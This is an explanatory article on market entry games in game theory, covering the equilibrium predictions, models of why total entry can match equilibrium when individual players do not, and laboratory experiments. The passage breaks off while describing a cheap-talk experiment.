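# Market entry games: why total entry can match equilibrium when individual players do not

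## The market entry game and what its equilibria predict

A market entry game is a model from game theory in which a group of players decide simultaneously, without talking to each other, whether to enter a market or stay out. Staying out is safe, but each entrant earns less as more players enter, so entering pays well only if enough others stay out. Economists use the game to think about firms considering a new industry, drivers choosing a road, and people wondering whether a bar will be too full.

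The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran an early version of the game in pilot experiments and compared the number of entrants with the number that game theory predicts. "To a psychologist, it looks like magic," he wrote in 1988 (quoted in Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*). Nobody had told the players who should enter, and they could not arrange it among themselves. Later experiments also found a match. *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports totals that fit the prediction extremely well, but also large differences between individuals that did not shrink with practice. The economist Jack Ochs surveyed this research in 1998 and concluded that individual behaviour in every one of the experiments was at odds with equilibrium (quoted in Duffy and Hopkins, 2004, *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*). Equilibrium theory thus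 predicted total entry well but not individual behaviour, even though game theorists derive the total from what each player should do.

### The payoffs

The standard laboratory version goes back to Amnon Rapoport, who introduced it in 1995. There are N players. Write m for total entry, the number who go in, and c for the capacity of the market. Then

- staying out pays v;
- entering pays v + r(c − m).

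Both v and r are positive constants, and all players know v, r and c before choosing. The count m includes the entrant herself, which matters below. The capacity c is the break-even point, the number of entrants at which entering and staying out pay the same. Entering pays more than staying out when there are fewer than c entrants and less when there are more. A twentieth player can still enter a market with a capacity of eleven, but she and all the other entrants will earn less than they would by staying out.

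This section uses an example from Sundali and Seale (2004), *The Value of Cheap-Talk and Costly Signals in Coordinating Market Entry Decisions*, in which N = 20, c = 11, v = 1 and r = 2. Staying out always pays 1. A lone entrant would earn 1 + 2(11 − 1) = 21. Ten entrants earn 3 each, eleven earn 1 each, and twelve earn −1 each. If all twenty enter, each loses 17.

### Equilibria in which nobody randomizes

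A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a pure equilibrium of this game, each player chooses "in" or "out" without randomizing, and no entrant would gain by staying out, nor would anyone who stayed out gain by entering.

An entrant earns v + r(c − m) and would earn v by staying out, so no entrant gains by leaving as long as m is at most c. A player who stays out earns v and would earn v + r(c − m − 1) by entering, so no outsider gains by entering as long as m is at least c − 1. In equilibrium both conditions hold, so total entry lies between c − 1 and c. When c is a whole number, total entry can equal either c − 1 or c.

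In the example that means 10 or 11 entrants, and it is easy to check by hand:

- With 11 in, entrants earn 1 and would earn 1 outside, so leaving gains them nothing. Any of the nine outsiders who went in would make it 12 and earn −1 in place of 1.
- With 10 in, entrants earn 3 and would drop to 1 by leaving. An outsider who joined would make it 11 and earn 1, which he has already.

At 12 the arrangement breaks down, since each entrant is losing 1 and could have 1 by staying out. At 9 it breaks down from the other side: an outsider who joins becomes the tenth entrant and earns 3. (If c is not a whole number, only one total survives, the largest whole number below c.)

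The equilibrium number of entrants does not depend on v or r. Doubling r doubles the payoff lost by a mistake but leaves the equilibrium total unchanged. Anything that shifts the break-even point does change the total. *Coordination and Miss-Coordination in Market Entry Games* (Bejarano and Shortle, 2011) uses a version in which staying out pays 17 and entering pays 15 + 2(c − m) minus an entry fee. With c set at 8 and no fee, entrants start 2 points behind, which lowers the equilibrium from 7 or 8 entrants to 6 or 7. A fee of 4 lowers it by two more, to 4 or 5. An experimenter can therefore shift the break-even point and check whether total entry changes as predicted, which is a much harder test than matching a single prediction once.

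The equilibrium total is not a good outcome for the group either. With 11 entrants, the twenty players in the example earn 20 between them, the same as if they had all stayed out. With 10 they earn 40. The most they could earn is 80, with 5 or 6 entrants, and Sundali and Seale note that the best number of entrants for the group is generally about half of capacity. But 6 entrants is not an equilibrium, because any player staying out could earn 9 points by becoming the seventh. When people say that a group got the total "right" in this game, they mean that it reached the equilibrium number, not that it did well.

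The bigger difficulty is determining which players enter. Any 10 or 11 of the twenty will do, and there are 352,716 ways to choose them. This would not matter if the players moved one after another. As Camerer and colleagues point out for a close relative of this game, early movers would fill the market, and later ones would see that it was full and stay out. Players who move at the same time cannot see what the others have chosen. They are also identical, so nothing in the rules makes one a more natural entrant than another.

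### Equilibria in which players randomize

No pure equilibrium has all twenty players making the same choice, even though the players are identical. If all twenty enter, they do very badly, and if all twenty stay out, 21 points go unclaimed. The only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where each player independently enters with the same probability p.

A player is willing to leave her choice to a coin only if both options pay the same on average. Suppose the other N − 1 players each enter with probability p. If she goes in, she should expect (N − 1)p others and herself, so entering pays v + r(c − 1 − (N − 1)p) on average. That equals v when the bracket is zero:

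p = (c − 1)/(N − 1)

In the example, p = 10/19, or about 53 percent. Expected entry is 20 × 10/19, or about 10.5, which is between the two pure-strategy equilibrium totals.

Because the 20 players randomize independently, the total number of entrants varies from round to round. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far it strays from its average, is √(20 × 10/19 × 9/19), or about 2.2. The total is 10 or 11 in only about one round in three. In nearly one round in five it is 7 or lower, or 14 or higher, and with 14 in the market each entrant loses 5. These outcomes occur by chance even when everyone is playing the equilibrium strategy.

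In a large family of equilibria between the two extremes, only some players randomize. In the general form given by Duffy and Hopkins, j players always enter, k players never do, and the rest enter with probability (c − 1 − j)/(N − j − k − 1). If five of the twenty players always enter and five always stay out, the remaining ten must each enter with probability 5/9. Expected entry is then 10.6, and the standard deviation falls to 1.6 because fewer players are randomizing. The five who always enter average 1.9 a round, while everyone else averages 1. The five who stay out still wouldn't gain by entering, because an extra entrant would push the expected total past capacity. When c is a whole number, there are also equilibria in which ten players always enter, nine always stay out, and the twentieth enters with any probability, since he earns 1 either way.

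### What they agree on

These equilibria all put expected entry between c − 1 and c, as any equilibrium of the game must. Call the expected total M, and suppose it were above c. A player who enters with probability q faces M − q other entrants on average. If she entered for certain, the expected total would be M − q + 1, which is at least M and so also above c. Every player would therefore lose by entering, so nobody should enter, which contradicts M being above c. Now suppose M were below c − 1. Even if one player switched to entering for certain, the expected total would stay below c, so every player should enter. M would then be N, which contradicts M being below c − 1.

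The argument depends only on the payoff being linear. Because each extra entrant lowers the payoff from entering by the same amount r, a player who cares about average earnings needs to know only the average number of other entrants. This is true whichever equilibrium the players are in, so the forecast of total entry is unusually robust for a game with so many equilibria, even though the equilibria differ in everything else they predict.

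| Equilibrium (N = 20, c = 11) | Expected entrants | Standard deviation | What a player does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, 11 enter | 11 | 0 | Always in or always out |
| Pure, 10 enter | 10 | 0 | Always in or always out |
| 5 always in, 5 always out, 10 randomize | 10.6 | 1.6 | Depends on the player |
| Symmetric mixed | 10.5 | 2.2 | Enters 53 percent of the time |

### Three predictions to test separately

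"The data fit Nash equilibrium" can therefore mean three different things, and a lot of confusion about these experiments comes from failing to distinguish the three.

The average total is the easiest prediction to satisfy. In the example, it should fall between 10 and 11 in any equilibrium. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026) study players who adapt by trial and error in the mathematical paper *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*. They say that the group has achieved "aggregate learning" once expected entry settles into the range from c − 1 to c, and they examine individual players' behavior separately.

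Round-to-round variation in total entry is a stricter test than the average. The total is the same every round in a pure equilibrium and has a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Larger variation doesn't fit any equilibrium in the table, even if the average does. For example, if twenty players all follow the same fair coin toss, they average 10 entrants over many rounds, which matches the first prediction. But in each round either everyone enters or no one does, so the average is useless for planning for any particular round.

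The equilibria also predict how each player behaves. Over 100 rounds of the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters about 53 times on average, and chance alone would keep nearly all of them between 43 and 63. Each also switches between entering and staying out in about half of all rounds. In a pure equilibrium, players enter every round or never, so they do not switch at all. Real groups can miss both patterns and still match the predicted average. Suppose ten players enter 80 percent of the time and the other ten 25 percent of the time. Expected entry is 8 + 2.5 = 10.5, about what equilibrium predicts, but none of the twenty is playing a best response. The frequent entrants average 1.6 when they enter, against 1 for staying out, so they should always enter, while the others average only 0.5 when they enter and should always stay out.

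Kahneman came to see the total as the less mysterious part of his puzzle. In a later account, which Bejarano and Shortle quote, he wrote that it took him some time to realize that the magic was an equilibrium, and that the pattern existed because no other could be sustained. This explains the average reasonably well, but not how people who are not at an equilibrium individually come to produce one together.

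The equilibrium conditions alone do not determine which equilibrium, if any, to expect. Duffy and Hopkins observe that when identical people play once, the symmetric equilibrium has an obvious appeal, even though it requires everybody to randomize. When the game is repeated, they expect, based on models of learning, that the group will gradually sort into players who always enter and players who always stay out.

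### Two variants

Much of the evidence comes from games with slightly different payoffs, and the differences affect what counts as a correct total.

The economist W. Brian Arthur named the El Farol problem after a bar in Santa Fe. Each week N people decide independently whether to go. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) defines the payoffs so that a visitor gains U if attendance is at or below a threshold L, loses D if it is above, and gets 0 by staying at home. Arthur was interested in how people might forecast attendance from past weeks, since any forecast that everyone shares will be wrong. If everyone expects an empty bar, everyone goes. Bou Dagher and colleagues class the problem as a well-known example of a market entry game. The business entry game in Camerer and colleagues' paper has the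 same structure, with entrants earning 1 if there is room and 0 if there is not, while those who stay out earn a certain 0.5.

In the linear game, a twelfth entrant lowers each other entrant's payoff by 2 points, whereas at El Farol one visitor too many makes the evening bad for everyone there. A pure equilibrium now has exactly L people attending, each of whom strictly prefers to be there. The symmetric mixed equilibrium no longer has a simple formula. Each person must be indifferent between going and staying at home, which requires the chance of finding room to equal D/(U + D), where U is the gain from a quiet evening and D is the loss from a crowded one. The stakes therefore matter here, unlike in the linear game. With 20 people and a threshold of 11, average attendance in the mixed equilibrium is about 11 if a crowded evening is as bad as a quiet one is good, but about 9 if the crowded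 evening is four times as bad. Attendance that stays slightly below the threshold may thus be consistent with equilibrium, and the linear game's rule "between c − 1 and c" cannot be applied here without checking.

In the two-road congestion game, every commuter has to travel and picks one of two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. There is no longer a safe payment v, so the outcome of either choice depends on what the others do. Suppose 20 commuters choose between a main road that takes 10 minutes plus 2 for every car on it, and a back road that takes 20 minutes plus 1 for every car. With ten cars on each, both trips take 30 minutes. A driver who switched to the back road would take 31 minutes, and one who switched to the main road would take 32, so nobody switches. If an eleventh car moves to the main road, the trip there takes 32 minutes and the back road takes 29. One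 driver switching back closes the whole gap, because this makes the main road 2 minutes faster and the back road 1 minute slower.

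## Theory: why the total can be right when the players are not

Total entry can be close to the equilibrium number even when the group is not playing an equilibrium. At least four mechanisms can produce this match, and each depends on a different condition. Those conditions determine whether the match will survive a change in the game or the players, but a correct total is not enough to identify which mechanism was at work.

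### Independent errors cancel

Some players enter when they should stay out, and others do the reverse. In a large group these mistakes tend to cancel if players make them independently. The variance of total entry shows how much the canceling depends on this independence.

Suppose each of N players enters with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the choices of any two of them. Count an entrant as 1 and anyone else as 0, so that each choice has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρp(1 − p), which gives

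Var(m) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 50 players each enter half the time and choose independently, the number of entrants has a variance of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. If ρ rises to 0.1, the bracket grows from 1 to 5.9 and the standard deviation to 8.6. Any two players then make the same choice in 55 percent of rounds instead of 50, a difference that would be hard to notice by watching them. The standard deviation still more than doubles because the correlation applies to all 1,225 pairs of players.

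A shared rumour is enough to correlate players' decisions. Suppose all 50 players hear the same news before each round, and good and bad news are equally common. Each player enters with probability 0.66 after good news and 0.34 after bad news. Each still enters half the time over the long run, and the correlation between any two players' decisions, ρ, is about 0.1. But about 33 players enter after good news and about 17 after bad, so the total is seldom near 25.

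Adding players does not cure this. The standard deviation of the entry share, m/N, falls toward zero when choices are independent, but with a positive correlation it stops falling at √(ρp(1 − p)). For p = 0.5 that looks as follows, in percentage points:

| Players | Spread of entry share, ρ = 0 | Spread of entry share, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 17.2 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 15.9 |
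| 10,000 | 0.5 | 15.8 |

If the entry decisions of any two players have correlation ρ, the share of players who enter varies at least as much as it would with 1/ρ independent players, no matter how large the group is. When ρ is 0.1, that means ten independent players. Copies of one AI model that all receive the same message could have a ρ far higher than 0.1.

Positive correlation between players' choices also lowers the average payoff from entering, even when the average total is exactly right. When one player enters, each of the others enters with probability p + ρ(1 − p) instead of p. In the earlier example, there are 20 players, the capacity is 11 and everyone enters 10/19 of the time. If choices are independent, an entrant on average meets 10 others and earns 1, the same as staying out. If ρ = 0.1, she on average meets 10.9 others and earns −0.8.

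Some evidence suggests that people sense this. *The impact of perceived similarity on tacit coordination* compares entry games with stag hunts, in which the ambitious choice succeeds only if the other player makes it too. People who thought their counterpart resembled them took more risk in the stag hunt and less in the entry game, where both players get nothing if they both choose their preferred option.

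Wide and lasting differences between players, on the other hand, can make total entry easier to predict, even though they look like evidence against equilibrium theory. If players choose independently but with different probabilities, the total varies less than it would if they all used the average probability. In the earlier group of ten frequent entrants (80 percent) and ten occasional ones (25 percent), total entry has a standard deviation of 1.9, compared with 2.2 for twenty players who all enter 52.5 percent of the time.

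For total entry to match equilibrium, errors in what people do must cancel out, and beliefs that are right on average don't guarantee this. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, studied economic models in which expectations are correct only as an average over all agents. They found that these models typically settle at a systematically different equilibrium from models in which every agent's expectation is correct. The entry game shows why. Suppose 12 of the 20 players expect 9 others to enter, and the remaining 8 expect 15. The 12 expect room and enter, while the 8 stay out. Each entrant then faces 11 others and each outsider 12, an average of 11.4, which is also the average belief. Yet total entry is 12, above the equilibrium range, and every entrant loses a point. An outsider who overestimates entry by 3 doesn't offset an entrant who underestimates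 it by 2, because a player's belief affects total entry only through the decision to enter or stay out.

Independence only narrows the spread around the group's average, so something else has to correct a mistake that everyone shares. If 50 players all enter ten percentage points too often, 5 too many will enter the market on average.

### Players offset one another's mistakes

Negative feedback can make total entry match equilibrium even when individual players' choices do not. Economists call choices strategic substitutes when a player wants to do less of something as others do more of it, and strategic complements when she wants to do more. Entering a crowded market is an example of substitutes, while adopting a messaging app is an example of complements, because the app is worth more when one's friends are on it.

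Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, considered economies that mix sophisticated agents, who forecast correctly, with naive agents, who do not. When choices are substitutes, sophisticated agents have a disproportionate influence on the outcome because they gain by acting against the naive agents' errors. When choices are complements, they gain by going along with those errors. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) showed that naive agents have the disproportionate influence in macroeconomic models with complements.

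Suppose every player picks a number, and the best number to pick is a constant plus b times the group's average. Half the players pick 10 too high, which would make the average 5 too high if the other half did not react. Let D be the actual error in the average. The other half react by shifting their numbers by bD, so D = 5 + bD/2.

- With b = 0.8 (complements), D = 5/0.6, or 8.3. The clever half have made things worse.
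- With b = −0.8 (substitutes), D = 5/1.4, or 3.6.

In the entry game the offset can be complete, because any difference in expected payoff between entering and staying out gives every rational player a reason to switch. Suppose five of the twenty players always enter, whatever the capacity. If the other fifteen kept entering with probability 10/19, expected entry would be 12.9. If they know about the five, they lower their probability to 5/14, and expected entry is 10.4.

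In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005), Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran argued that when choices are strategic substitutes, a minority of rational people may be enough to produce the outcome that theory predicts for a wholly rational population, while under strategic complements a little irrationality can move the outcome a long way. If twenty players toss coins to decide whether to enter a market with a capacity of 8, an average of 10 enter, which is 2 too many. If four of them are replaced by players who know what the rest are doing, those four stay out. The sixteen coin-tossers then supply 8 entrants on average, which is in the equilibrium range, although four-fifths of the group are still choosing at random.

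The same example shows the limit of this argument. At a capacity of 5, the four rational players again stay out, but entry is still 8 because they can do nothing more to lower it. Offsetting works only while the naive players leave room for it, which is most likely at middling capacities and least likely when the right number of entrants is close to none or all. Camerer and Fehr (2006), in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, make the general point that totals can be near Nash equilibrium or far from it, depending on whether players who think hard "mimic or erase" the effects of those who hardly think at all.

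This assumes that the rational players know how many others will err. Real players more often learn this afterwards, from the last round's result, so whether the error shrinks depends on how strongly they react. If the group should have 11 entrants and had 8, and 5 outsiders respond by entering, there will be 13 entrants and the error will shrink from 3 to 2. If 7 enter, there will be 15 and the error will grow to 4. If k players switch for each missing or extra entrant, the next round's error is (1 − k) times the last one, so the gap closes only if k is between 0 and 2. When all the players respond to the same result in the same way, the group can swing from an empty market to a full one. Feedback then correlates the players' errors, which stops them from cancelling.

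Arthur's El Farol simulation avoided those swings. His agents used rules of thumb to forecast attendance from earlier weeks. In *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, Zambrano showed analytically that this method produces a distribution of attendance much like that in the game's Nash equilibria. Total attendance can therefore be close to equilibrium even when individuals don't forecast it correctly.

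### Noise can leave the average almost unchanged

Players may also choose with random error that does not show in total entry. Quantal response equilibrium is the standard way to model this. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe it as a generalization of Nash equilibrium in which "better responses" replace best responses. Players choose an option more often the higher its expected payoff, so mistakes that lose more are rarer, and each player's beliefs correctly account for the others' mistakes.

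In the usual logit version, a player who expects to gain x by entering does so with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λx)). The parameter λ measures sensitivity to payoffs. At λ = 0 she tosses a coin, and as λ grows she comes ever closer to always taking the better option. In the entry game, if each of the others enters with probability p, the expected gain is x = r(c − 1 − (N − 1)p). In equilibrium she enters with the same probability p as everyone else. Putting that into the logit formula and taking logarithms of the odds gives

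ln(p/(1 − p)) = λr(c − 1 − (N − 1)p)

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so there is exactly one solution. Only the product λr matters. At λr = 2, a player who expects one entrant fewer than the break-even number, and who would therefore gain r by going in, does so 88 percent of the time. At λr = 0.2 she does so only 55 percent of the time. With 20 players the expected totals are:

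| Capacity | Coin tosses (λr = 0) | λr = 0.2 | λr = 2 | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 19 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 17.8 | 18.9 |

In the middle row, where capacity is 11, players who ignore the payoffs entirely still average 10 entrants, which is within the equilibrium range. An experimenter who ran only that game would find excellent agreement with theory but learn almost nothing about whether the players were rational.

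Noise in players' choices pulls the entry rate toward one half. At the mixed equilibrium, entering and staying out have the same expected payoff, so a noisy player would choose each with probability one half. If the equilibrium probability of entry is already close to one half, noise has little effect on total entry. If it is lower, too many players enter, which makes entering worse than staying out, and the entry rate settles between the equilibrium probability and one half. At high capacities, the equilibrium probability is above one half, and too few players enter.

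Goeree and Holt had earlier raised this as an objection to the whole run of successes, arguing that Nash equilibrium may predict well only where players lose about as much by erring in one direction as in the other. The 2018 primer illustrates this with a small congestion example. Two players choose between two locations. The first pays V − p, where p is the probability that the other player goes there, and the second always pays 0.5. Players choose noisily, picking each location with probability proportional to its payoff. When V = 1, they choose the first location half the time, which is also the symmetric Nash prediction. When V = 5/3, the first location is better whatever the other player does, so in Nash equilibrium both always choose it. The noisy players choose it only two-thirds of the time, so the same rule matches Nash equilibrium exactly when V = 1 but not when V = 5/3.

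Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that a theory with adjustable noise can fit anything. Goeree and colleagues quote them and accept that this is true of the most general form of the model. If the random disturbances to the two options' payoffs can have different distributions, a modeller can make inferior choices as common as he likes. Goeree and colleagues therefore require the disturbances to be independent and identically distributed, as applied economists routinely do. Players then choose the better option at least half the time, whatever distribution the disturbances share.

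In an entry game with 20 players and a capacity of 3, this assumption implies that average entry must lie between 2.1 and 10, so persistent entry below 2.1 would refute the model. At a capacity of 19, average entry must lie between 10 and 18.9. At a capacity of 11, the range is only 10 to 10.5, so the model predicts nearly the same entry whatever the amount of noise. Experiments are therefore more informative when they vary capacity widely and check whether entry still follows it at very low and very high values.

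Group size also matters. Rearranging the equation shows that the error in the expected number of *other* entrants, (N − 1)p − (c − 1), equals −ln(p/(1 − p))/(λr), which depends on N only through p. With 200 players, a mixed-equilibrium probability of 10 percent and λr = 2, noise adds only about 1 entrant to the expected 20. In a group of 20 with nearly the same equilibrium probability and the same λr, it also adds about 1, but to an expected 2. Large groups therefore look more rational than small ones with equally noisy players, because feedback from the payoffs keeps the error to about one entrant, which is a smaller share of the total in a large group. This holds only if an extra entrant lowers the others' payoffs as much in the large group as in the small one. On a wide road, where one more car hardly slows the others, r is smaller and the large group's advantage shrinks or disappears.

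### Players who reason to different depths fill gaps

None of this explains very well how a group can get close to equilibrium on its first attempt. Camerer and colleagues observe that entry comes close to demand even in one-shot experiments, where players have no results to learn from, and quantal response equilibrium assumes that each player knows how noisy the others are. Their cognitive hierarchy model drops that assumption. All but the most thoughtless players still choose the best response to their beliefs, but those beliefs need not be correct. In quantal response equilibrium, beliefs are correct but players don't always choose the best response.

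The model sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they do. Zero-step players ignore the others and choose at random, so half of them enter. One-step players believe everyone else is a zero-step player and choose the best reply. Two-step players believe the others are a mixture of zero-step and one-step players, and so on. Players at each level know the relative proportions of players at lower levels, but don't consider that anyone else might reason as many steps as they do, or more. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of k-step players is e^(−τ)τ^k/k! and τ is the average number of steps.

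Camerer and colleagues apply this model to their business entry game, where entering is profitable only if there is room for everyone who enters. They fitted it to a 12-player experiment with capacities of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and their common estimate of τ was 0.73. This estimate implies that 48 percent of players choose by coin toss, 35 percent think one step ahead, 13 percent think two steps ahead, and few think further.

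This example assumes there is room for 4 of the 12 players, or 33 percent. It uses the model's large-group version, in which no single player affects the total.

- The zero-step players toss coins, which puts 24 percent of the whole group into the market.
- One-step players expect half of the others to enter, far more than the market can hold, so they stay out.
- Two-step players foresee both of these things. They expect 29 percent entry, see that there is still room, and go in. Entry rises to 37 percent.
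- Players who think three steps or more expect slightly too much entry and stay out.

The result is 4.4 entrants where there is room for 4, even though nobody in the group has correct beliefs about the others and about half form no beliefs about them. Everyone chooses at the same time, but the deeper thinkers behave as if they were moving after the shallower ones and could see how much room was left. Camerer and colleagues therefore call the process "pseudo-sequential".

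The same calculation for all five capacities gives the following (the published estimate of τ does not use the large-group simplification, so the figures are approximate):

| Room for | Predicted entrants, τ = 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 9.1 |

In the model, entry rises steadily with capacity, the pattern that surprised Kahneman, but less steeply than equilibrium predicts. When the market has room for only 2, everyone who thinks at all stays out, but the coin-tossers alone still overfill it. When it has room for 10, every thinker enters, but half of the coin-tossers stay out. Camerer and colleagues report that the experimental data also show too much entry at low capacities and too little at high ones. They also found that the model fitted the choices substantially better than Nash equilibrium did.

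The mechanism requires a mix of players who think to different depths. If all 12 players were one-step thinkers, none would enter a market with room for 4, and all of them would enter a market with room for 8. A rival version of the model, in which each player believes that everybody else is exactly one step behind, fails for a related reason. Players at odd and even steps do opposite things, so the total jumps once, at a capacity of one half, instead of rising gradually with capacity. Even in the original version, too much thinking (τ above about 1.25) should make entry slightly higher just below a capacity of one half than just above it. This is because one-step thinkers all stay out below one half and all enter above it, and the deeper thinkers overreact to them. Camerer and colleagues suggest testing this with 100 players and capacities of 49 and 51, though they expect the effect to be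 small.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this account. It attributes the errors at both ends to zero-step players tossing coins, which Camerer and colleagues themselves call a placeholder assumption. The estimate of τ for entry games is also only about half the 1.5 they recommend for games in general, and at 1.5 the share of coin-tossers would fall from 48 to 22 percent. Finally, they report an estimate for only four of the five capacities. The missing one is presumably the middle one, where half the players enter whatever the value of τ, so the data cannot distinguish deep thinkers from coin-tossers any better than they could under quantal response.

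The two models also predict the same errors in the total, with too many entrants when capacity is low and too few when it is high. Totals alone will therefore not easily distinguish the models, but individual choices might. Under quantal response, every player enters in some rounds and stays out in others at the same capacity. In the cognitive hierarchy, only the players who toss a coin do this. The others make the same choice each time they face the same capacity, unless experience changes how they think.

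## Laboratory experiments in which total entry matched equilibrium

Kahneman's remark about magic comes from a 1988 chapter, "Experimental Economics: A Psychological Perspective". Reinhard Selten and Werner Güth had already published a paper on equilibrium selection in market entry games in 1982. The systematic experiments began with Rapoport's *Individual Strategies in a Market Entry Game* (1995), which cited both earlier works. Rapoport and Ido Erev later used Kahneman's word in the title of *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998), an experiment on what players need to know.

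### Rapoport's first experiment

Rapoport's players were PhD students with quantitative training who played a 20-round game three times. *Market Entry Decisions In An Experimental Game Setting* (Seale and Olson, 2001) describes the procedure. Before each round, the experimenter announced the market's capacity. Each of ten capacities came up once in the first ten rounds and once in the second ten, in random order. The players then decided privately whether to enter, without talking to one another. In one session they learned the number of entrants and their own payoff after every round, while in another they learned nothing until all the rounds were over.

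Entry rose with capacity in both sessions. In the final session, the correlation between entry and capacity averaged 0.91, and the gap between capacity and the number of entrants averaged 1.2, compared with 0 or 1 in equilibrium. Players in the session without feedback could not have been correcting the previous round's mistake, so at least some of the match must come from how people think about the game before they have any experience of it.

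Individual players did not play the symmetric mixed equilibrium. With experience they stuck more closely to pure strategies, which differed markedly from one player to the next. Rapoport nevertheless found that total entry supported the equilibrium prediction.

To see how fixed rules can do this, suppose that each of 20 players has a cutoff and enters whenever the capacity is at least that high. Player 1 has a cutoff of 1, player 2 a cutoff of 2, and so on up to 20. If the experimenter announces a capacity of 7, players 1 to 7 enter. Total entry always equals capacity, which is a pure equilibrium, and nobody randomizes or needs to know anyone else's cutoff. But the cutoffs have to differ. If all 20 players had a cutoff of 10, nobody would enter when the capacity was below 10, and all 20 would enter when it was 10 or more. Some of the individual differences in these experiments may therefore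 be part of the reason that total entry matched equilibrium.

### Twenty players and a hundred rounds

Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, reported two experiments with groups of 20. They found that total entry became coordinated quickly, although the players differed considerably in how they decided. According to Sundali and Seale, three groups in the longer experiment played 100 rounds each with the payoffs from the earlier example, 1 for staying out and 1 + 2(c − m) for entering. Each block of ten rounds used every odd capacity from 1 to 19 once.

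Seale and Olson print the number of entrants in every round for three groups of 20 who played this same design. These are very probably the 1995 groups, because the average distance from equilibrium is the same in both accounts, 2.1 entrants in the first block and 0.8 in the second. After each round, a computer told the players how many had entered and what they had earned. Combining the three groups gives 30 rounds at each capacity:

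| Capacity | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Average entry | Lowest and highest in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1 to 8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 2 to 12 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 3 to 13 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 3 to 14 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 4 to 17 |
| 13 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 8 to 17 |
| 15 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10 to 18 |
| 17 | 16.8 | 16.5 | 13 to 19 |
| 19 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 17 to 20 |

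Average entry is close to equilibrium at every capacity, within 0.7 of the range from c − 1 to c. This holds at low and high capacities as well as in the middle, where, as the previous section showed, players who decided by coin toss would also come close. The three groups' averages are also similar, never differing by more than 1.1 at the same capacity. Compared with the symmetric mixed equilibrium, slightly too many players enter small markets and slightly too few enter large ones, as noisy choice predicts.

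The distance between total entry and equilibrium is a better measure of fit than the correlation between capacity and entry, which most reports of these experiments emphasize. In these three groups, the distance fell below 1 player after the first block and stayed there on average. The correlation averaged 0.95, 0.93 and 0.96, and Sundali's dissertation, *An experimental investigation of market entry problems*, reports correlations consistently above 0.90 across three experiments. However, the correlation can be high even when total entry is far from equilibrium. If all 20 players stayed out whenever the capacity was below 10 and all entered whenever it was above, the correlation would still be 0.87, although total entry would miss equilibrium by 4.5 players on average.

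Experience helped mainly at the start. The correlation in the first ten rounds was 0.79, 0.81 and 0.89 in the three groups. Seale and Olson also counted how often fewer players entered at a larger capacity than at the next smaller one in the same block. This happened 43 times, including eight in the first block and three in the last.

### The total kept fluctuating

The last column of the table shows how much entry varied between rounds. With room for 11, the second group had 13, 11, 11, 12, 8, 14, 13, 4, 17 and 9 entrants in its ten rounds. The average was 11.2, but the eighth and ninth of these rounds were the furthest from 11, even though the players had already seen at least 70 results. Collins and James compare the entry game with a market in which sellers post their own prices. They characterize typical entry-game data as showing cycling prices and find that free posting of prices promotes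 convergence.

The symmetric mixed equilibrium would produce fluctuations of this size. Total entry was exactly c or c − 1 in 141 of the 300 rounds, or 47 percent. If all 20 players had entered independently with the equilibrium probability, total entry would also have been c or c − 1 in 47 percent of rounds. The agreement is partly luck, because the groups reached these totals more often than independent players would have at high capacities and less often at some low ones. Still, both the average and the variability of total entry roughly matched the symmetric mixed equilibrium rather than a pure one.

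### Changing the game

The match survived several changes that might have upset it.

Total entry stayed close to equilibrium when players were uncertain about the capacity. Seale and Olson told one group only that the capacity would be one of three consecutive numbers, such as 6, 7 or 8, and told another that it would be one of five. Each number was equally likely. Because the payoff is linear, a player who cares only about average earnings should treat "6, 7 or 8" as 7, and the groups behaved as though they did. The correlation between entry and the middle capacity averaged 0.94 and 0.91 in the two groups. Over 100 rounds both groups entered 948 times, close to the 947 predicted by the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

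*Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* reports that total entry matched equilibrium extremely well both in games where staying out brought a gain and in games where it brought a loss. The equilibrium number of entrants doesn't depend on v, but people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Since entering was the only gamble available, the prospect of a loss could have led more players to enter than equilibrium predicts.

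Sundali and Seale let players announce their intentions before each of 50 rounds. Each player could say that she would enter, say that she would stay out, or give no indication. A computer showed everyone the number of announcements of each kind, and then the players made their real choices. In two groups of 20, the announcements were free and not binding. In two other groups, anyone who broke her word lost half a franc, or about 12 cents.

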